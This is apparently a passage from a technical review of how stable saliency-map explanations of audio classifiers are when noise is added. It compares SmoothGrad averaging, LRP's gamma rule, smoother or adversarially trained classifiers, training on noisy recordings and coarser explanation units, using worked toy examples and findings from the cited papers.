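The closest experiment on sound is in *Mitigating Representation-Dependent Degradation in Acoustic Signal-Based Fault Diagnosis of BLDC Motors*, a paper on finding faults in brushless electric motors. It uses cosine similarity to compare the Grad-CAM maps of noiseless recordings with those of the same recordings after industrial noise is added, and again after a program removes the noise. One classifier takes the waveform as input, and the other takes a spectrogram from 3 to 5 kHz. All maps are computed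 for the true class, and the test set contains 1,680 recordings.

Fixing the class means that both maps in each pair explain the same score. However, the classifier gets some test recordings wrong once noise is added, and for these the noisy map explains the score of a class that the classifier didn't choose. Separate averages for recordings with changed and unchanged answers would show whether the maps change only when the classifier's answer changes.

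The comparison also omits recordings for which Grad-CAM returned an empty map in any of the three conditions, because cosine similarity is undefined for a map of zeros. This removed 31 recordings (2 per cent) for the waveform classifier and 74 (4 per cent) for the spectrogram classifier. The average therefore excludes any recording whose map became empty only when noise was added, which is the most extreme form of instability.

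## What makes explanations more stable, and at what cost?

Researchers can make saliency maps more stable by averaging them over noisy copies of the input, changing the rule that computes them, training a smoother classifier, or explaining larger pieces of sound. Almost all the evidence for the first three comes from photographs, handwritten digits and tabular data. Audio experiments support using larger pieces, though they compared explanations across copies of a model rather than between clean and noisy recordings.

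### Averaging over noisy copies

In the two-bin classifier $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$, the gradient map flipped from (1, 0) to (0, 1) when noise moved the input from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.01). SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies, can remove most of this flip. Each copy has the gradient (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on which bin is larger after the noise. The first entry of the averaged map is therefore the probability that the first bin is larger,

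$$S_1=\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each bin and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution.

| SmoothGrad noise $\sigma$ | Map at (1.00, 0.99) | Map at (0.99, 1.01) | Distance between the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.08, 0.92) | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.44, 0.56) | 0.12 |
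| 1 | (0.503, 0.497) | (0.494, 0.506) | 0.01 |

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for any classifier whose gradient has a maximum length $G$, the averaged map moves at most a fixed multiple of $G/\sigma$ times as far as the input does. Doubling the noise level $\sigma$ therefore halves the limit.

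The printed multiple of ½ is too small. With $G=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, it implies that the map moves at most 5 times as far as the input, but in the example the map moves 5.3 times as far. The proof uses a distance between two probability distributions that is half of what the preceding step requires. Correcting this gives a multiple of 1, and the limit is still inversely proportional to the noise level $\sigma$.

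The theorem also covers a continuous form of LIME, which makes copies of the input with normally distributed noise instead of masked units, then fits a weighted sum to their scores. With enough copies, this method gives the same map as SmoothGrad. A SmoothGrad map therefore contains the weights of the sum that best fits the classifier's scores over the noisy copies. At (1.00, 0.99), raising $x_2$ by 0.10 raises the score by 0.09, and lowering it by 0.10 changes nothing. The plain gradient predicts no change in either case. The smoothed map predicts a rise or fall of 0.047, which is slightly wrong both times but halves the total squared error.

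These guarantees apply to an average over very many copies. With 25 copies in the two-bin example, the first entry has a standard deviation of about 0.1 from chance alone, which is larger than its change of 0.08 between the two inputs. Halving this random variation requires four times as many copies. Using the same random draws for the clean and the noisy input would also remove much of it.

Agarwal and colleagues tested both methods on simulated points, company bankruptcies and online shopping, using small networks with at most 15 inputs. SmoothGrad's maps stabilized after about 200 noisy copies, and sooner when the noise was weaker, so with few copies a larger $\sigma$ doesn't necessarily give a steadier map.

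### What the averaged map leaves out

The drawback of averaging is that the map describes a neighbourhood of inputs, not just the recording itself. At (1.00, 0.20), the second bin would have to rise by 0.80 to affect the score, so the plain gradient is correctly (1, 0). With $\sigma=0.1$ the smoothed map is still (1, 0), but with $\sigma=1$ it is (0.71, 0.29). The second bin receives over a quarter of the total because it is the larger bin in many of the noisy copies.

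Averaging can also hide a bin that matters. Suppose the score peaks when a bin has the value 1 and falls off with a slope of 1 on either side. As the bin moves from 0.99 to 1.01, the plain gradient jumps from +1 to −1. SmoothGrad with $\sigma=0.1$ moves only from 0.08 to −0.08, but such small values could wrongly suggest that the bin hardly matters, even though any sizeable change to it would lower the score. Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend averaging squared gradients so that positive and negative gradients don't cancel. In this example the squared gradient is 1 on both sides of the peak, so the average stays at 1, but it no longer shows the direction of the effect.

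Different values of $\sigma$ can give contradictory maps even when the gradients are squared. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore propose choosing the noise level at which the averaged squared gradients recover the most information about the classifier, or combining maps from several levels. Either rule would stop researchers from picking the level that gives the most pleasing map. Mehrpanah and colleagues tested both rules on photographs.

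For recordings, one could add hiss to the waveform of each copy instead of adding equal noise to every spectrogram bin. In the earlier example with 90 quiet bins, hiss at 20 dB raised those bins by 30 dB. If every copy gets further hiss of the same power, the quiet bins contain twice as much hiss power in copies of the noisy clip as in copies of the clean one. That is a difference of only about 3 dB, so the averaged maps should differ much less. But the map of the clean clip would then describe recordings with hiss in the silent gaps between barks, and could fail to show that the classifier used those gaps. No published study appears to have tested this on audio.

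### Changing how relevance is passed back

In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the gamma rule reduces the very large values that come from nearly cancelling contributions by giving positive contributions extra weight:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}+\gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}\big(z_{i'j}+\gamma z_{i'j}^+\big)}\,R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}^+$ is the contribution $z_{ij}$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Take again a unit with relevance 1 and contributions of 3 and −2.9, and suppose noise changes the second contribution to −2.8.

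| $\gamma$ | Relevance before the noise | Relevance after the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 and −29 | 15 and −14 |
| 0.04 | 14.2 and −13.2 | 9.8 and −8.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.9 and −2.9 | 3.5 and −2.5 |
| very large | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

The two values always add up to 1, so the gamma rule loses no relevance, unlike the epsilon rule. As $\gamma$ grows, the gamma rule approaches the $z^+$ rule that Frommholz and colleagues used in their audio networks.

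Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, derive a limit on the total size of the map, which multiplies from layer to layer. If the negative contributions to a unit are at most a fraction $c$ of the positive ones, one layer can multiply the total absolute relevance by at most

$$1+\frac{2c}{1-c+\gamma}.$$

With $c=0.5$, this factor is 3 for $\gamma=0$ and 2.25 for $\gamma=0.3$. Over ten layers, the limit falls from about 59,000 to about 3,300.

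Increasing $\gamma$ in the gamma rule makes maps smoother but also makes the maps for different classes more alike. Maess and colleagues compared settings on 100 photographs and 100 handwritten digits. With $\gamma=0.005$, the maps were noisy but specific to each class. With $\gamma=0.3$, they were smooth but distinguished poorly between classes. A value of 0.04 gave the best balance on both sets of images. They define stability as a limit on how strongly the method can amplify the outputs it explains. They did not compare maps before and after adding noise to the images, so the experiment supports the gamma rule for reducing scatter in a map but does not measure its effect when noise is added.

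The best value of $\gamma$ also depends on the test. When Maess and colleagues removed the highest-ranked 5 per cent of pixels and measured the fall in the class score, 0.3 worked best for photographs and 0.07 for digits. Choosing $\gamma$ for photographs by that test alone would therefore give 0.3, which they found too insensitive to the class.

Differences between the maps for each class matter a great deal because several sounds can overlap in a recording and all receive high scores. If the maps for "dog" and "traffic" mark the same loud bins of the roadside clip, they are of little use, however stable they are. The flat rule that Colussi and Ntalampiras used for urban sounds has the most extreme form of this weakness because it ignores what the network learned. A simple precaution is to compute maps for two classes in the same clip and check that they differ before counting either map's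 stability in its favor.

### Training a smoother classifier

Instead of smoothing the map, one can smooth the classifier. Replace the maximum in the two-bin example with

$$g(x_1,x_2)=0.1\,\ln\!\big(e^{10x_1}+e^{10x_2}\big),$$

which is close to the maximum but has no crease. Its plain gradient moves only from (0.52, 0.48) to (0.45, 0.55), almost like the SmoothGrad map with $\sigma=0.1$. The difference is that both bins now really do affect the score. At (1.00, 0.99), the new score is 1.06 instead of 1.00, so with a threshold of 1.05 the new classifier would report a dog where the old one would not. Its steady map correctly explains the new classifier but not the old one.

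Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) show in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that this link between smoothness and stability is general. They define an explanation method's astuteness as the probability that the maps of two nearby inputs differ by at most $\lambda$ times the distance between the inputs. If the classifier's score changes by at most $L$ times that distance, Shapley values and occlusion meet this condition with $\lambda=2\sqrt d\,L$, where $d$ is the number of features, and RISE meets it with $\lambda=\sqrt d\,L$. The result for Shapley values also requires the score to be smooth on masked inputs. This is a real restriction for audio classifiers, which can respond strongly to the values that replace masked parts of the input.

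In experiments on simulated data, tables and small images, limiting how quickly a network's score could change raised the astuteness of all three kinds of explanation method. Part of this improvement may only reflect scale, because dividing all of a classifier's logits by ten would also raise astuteness without changing its decisions or making the pattern of its maps steadier.

Adversarial training is another way to get a smoother classifier. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) finds that, in the setting it analyses, this training balances accuracy against the complexity of the classifier and the average size of its gradients. When size is measured by the sum of absolute values, small gradients tend to have many entries near zero, which explains why the maps look sparse. Because adversarial training produces a different classifier, the cleaner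 map does not give a clearer view of the original one.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* measures how much this reduces accuracy. It compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training that also blurs the outputs of an early layer. The last three columns give the change in the gradient map relative to the change in the network's output; lower is better.

| Images | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Accuracy, with blurring | Map change, ordinary | Map change, adversarial | Map change, with blurring |
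|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps more stable under random input noise, but it more than quadrupled the error rate on unattacked ImageNette images. The comparison of maps used only images that all three networks classified correctly, so it excludes those that the network got wrong because of adversarial training.

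A model can also be trained directly for stable maps. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the gradient map of an image differs from that of a slightly altered copy. The resulting maps were much harder to disturb. However, as with L-MAC's faithfulness scores, a good result was likely because the training targets almost the same quantity that the test measures. Separate tests would be needed to show whether the maps are also faithful.

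Maps of robust classifiers often look more convincing too. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) trained networks with different penalties on large gradients and measured how closely each map resembled its image. The resemblance grew with the network's robustness on photographs but levelled off on handwritten digits. Resemblance does not measure stability, however. For sound, a map that resembles its spectrogram would mark the loud bins, so comparing it with a simple loudness map is even more important.

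The closest evidence from audio comes from Kitłowski and colleagues, who found that shaped noise changed the saliency maps of some synthetic-music detectors more than others. Stability therefore seems to depend partly on the classifier, but none of the detectors was a smoothed version of another, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

### Training on noisy recordings

For audio, the natural counterpart is to mix noise into the training recordings, which engineers already do to keep classifiers accurate in noisy places. The classifier must then assign the same label with and without the noise, which should make it rely less on bins that noise can easily cover.

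The network in the earlier example recognises barking by a faint rasp at 6 kHz in clean recordings and by a harmonic at 600 Hz in noisy ones. After training on noisy recordings, it might use the harmonic in both cases. Its map would then be both stable and faithful, staying at 600 Hz when an experimenter adds hiss. But the classifier would no longer use the rasp, which may have helped it distinguish dogs from other animals in quiet recordings.

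Training with noise doesn't guarantee a stable saliency map, because it rewards the network only for consistent answers. The network could still learn to identify a sound by its rasp in clean clips and by a harmonic in noisy ones, in which case the map should change when noise is added.

No published study appears to compare the stability of saliency maps from audio classifiers trained with and without added noise. Paissan and colleagues trained their classifier on clips with background noise but did not compare its maps with those of a classifier trained on clean clips. In a direct test, researchers would train several copies of the same network each way, add the same hiss to the same test clips, and compare each copy's maps of the clips with and without the hiss. Several copies are necessary because maps from networks trained with different random starts can disagree considerably even without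 noise. Comparing the two groups' maps of clean clips would also show how far training with noise had changed the evidence the networks use.

### Larger pieces of sound

A map can also become more stable if it assigns one value to a whole word, phoneme or source. In the two-bin example, replacing both bins with zeros as a single unit lowers the score from 1.00 to 0 for the first input and from 1.01 to 0 for the second, so the unit's value barely changes. However, the map can no longer show which bin supplied the score.

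The limits derived by Khan and colleagues help explain why larger units give more stable explanations. If noise changes the score by at most 0.01, both for the full recording and for its masked versions, each Shapley value can change by at most 0.02, whatever the size of its unit. For a word with a value of 0.5, that is at most 4 per cent. If 64,064 bins share a score of 0.9 equally, each has a value of only 0.000014, and the limit is more than a thousand times as large. Actual changes may be far smaller, but the limit guarantees much less relative stability for small values.

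The evidence from speech fits this explanation. On spoken commands, Shen and colleagues found much better agreement between copies of a model only when they masked whole words. Masking the large unit therefore seems safer than averaging a detailed map afterwards. Gupta and colleagues averaged over phonemes, but they tested the result's faithfulness, not its stability under noise.

A coarse map can also appear stable because it cannot show a real change. If hiss makes the classifier switch from using the rasp at 6 kHz to using the harmonic at 600 Hz during the same bark, a map of time slices and a map that assigns one value to the dog's separated track both stay the same. They correctly show that the bark mattered, but not that the classifier now uses a different part of it. This is a serious loss for an engineer who needs to know which frequency a fault detector relies on, but it may not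 matter to someone checking whether a speech classifier used the right word.

Noise can also disturb the programs that define the units. A speech recogniser may place a word boundary at a different time in a noisy recording, and a source-separation program may put some of the hiss into the dog's track. The map may then change even if the classifier still uses the same evidence. Experimenters can keep the units fixed by finding the word boundaries in the clean recording and reusing them for the noisy copy. A user with only the noisy recording can't do this, so a test with fixed boundaries may overestimate how stable the maps are in practice.
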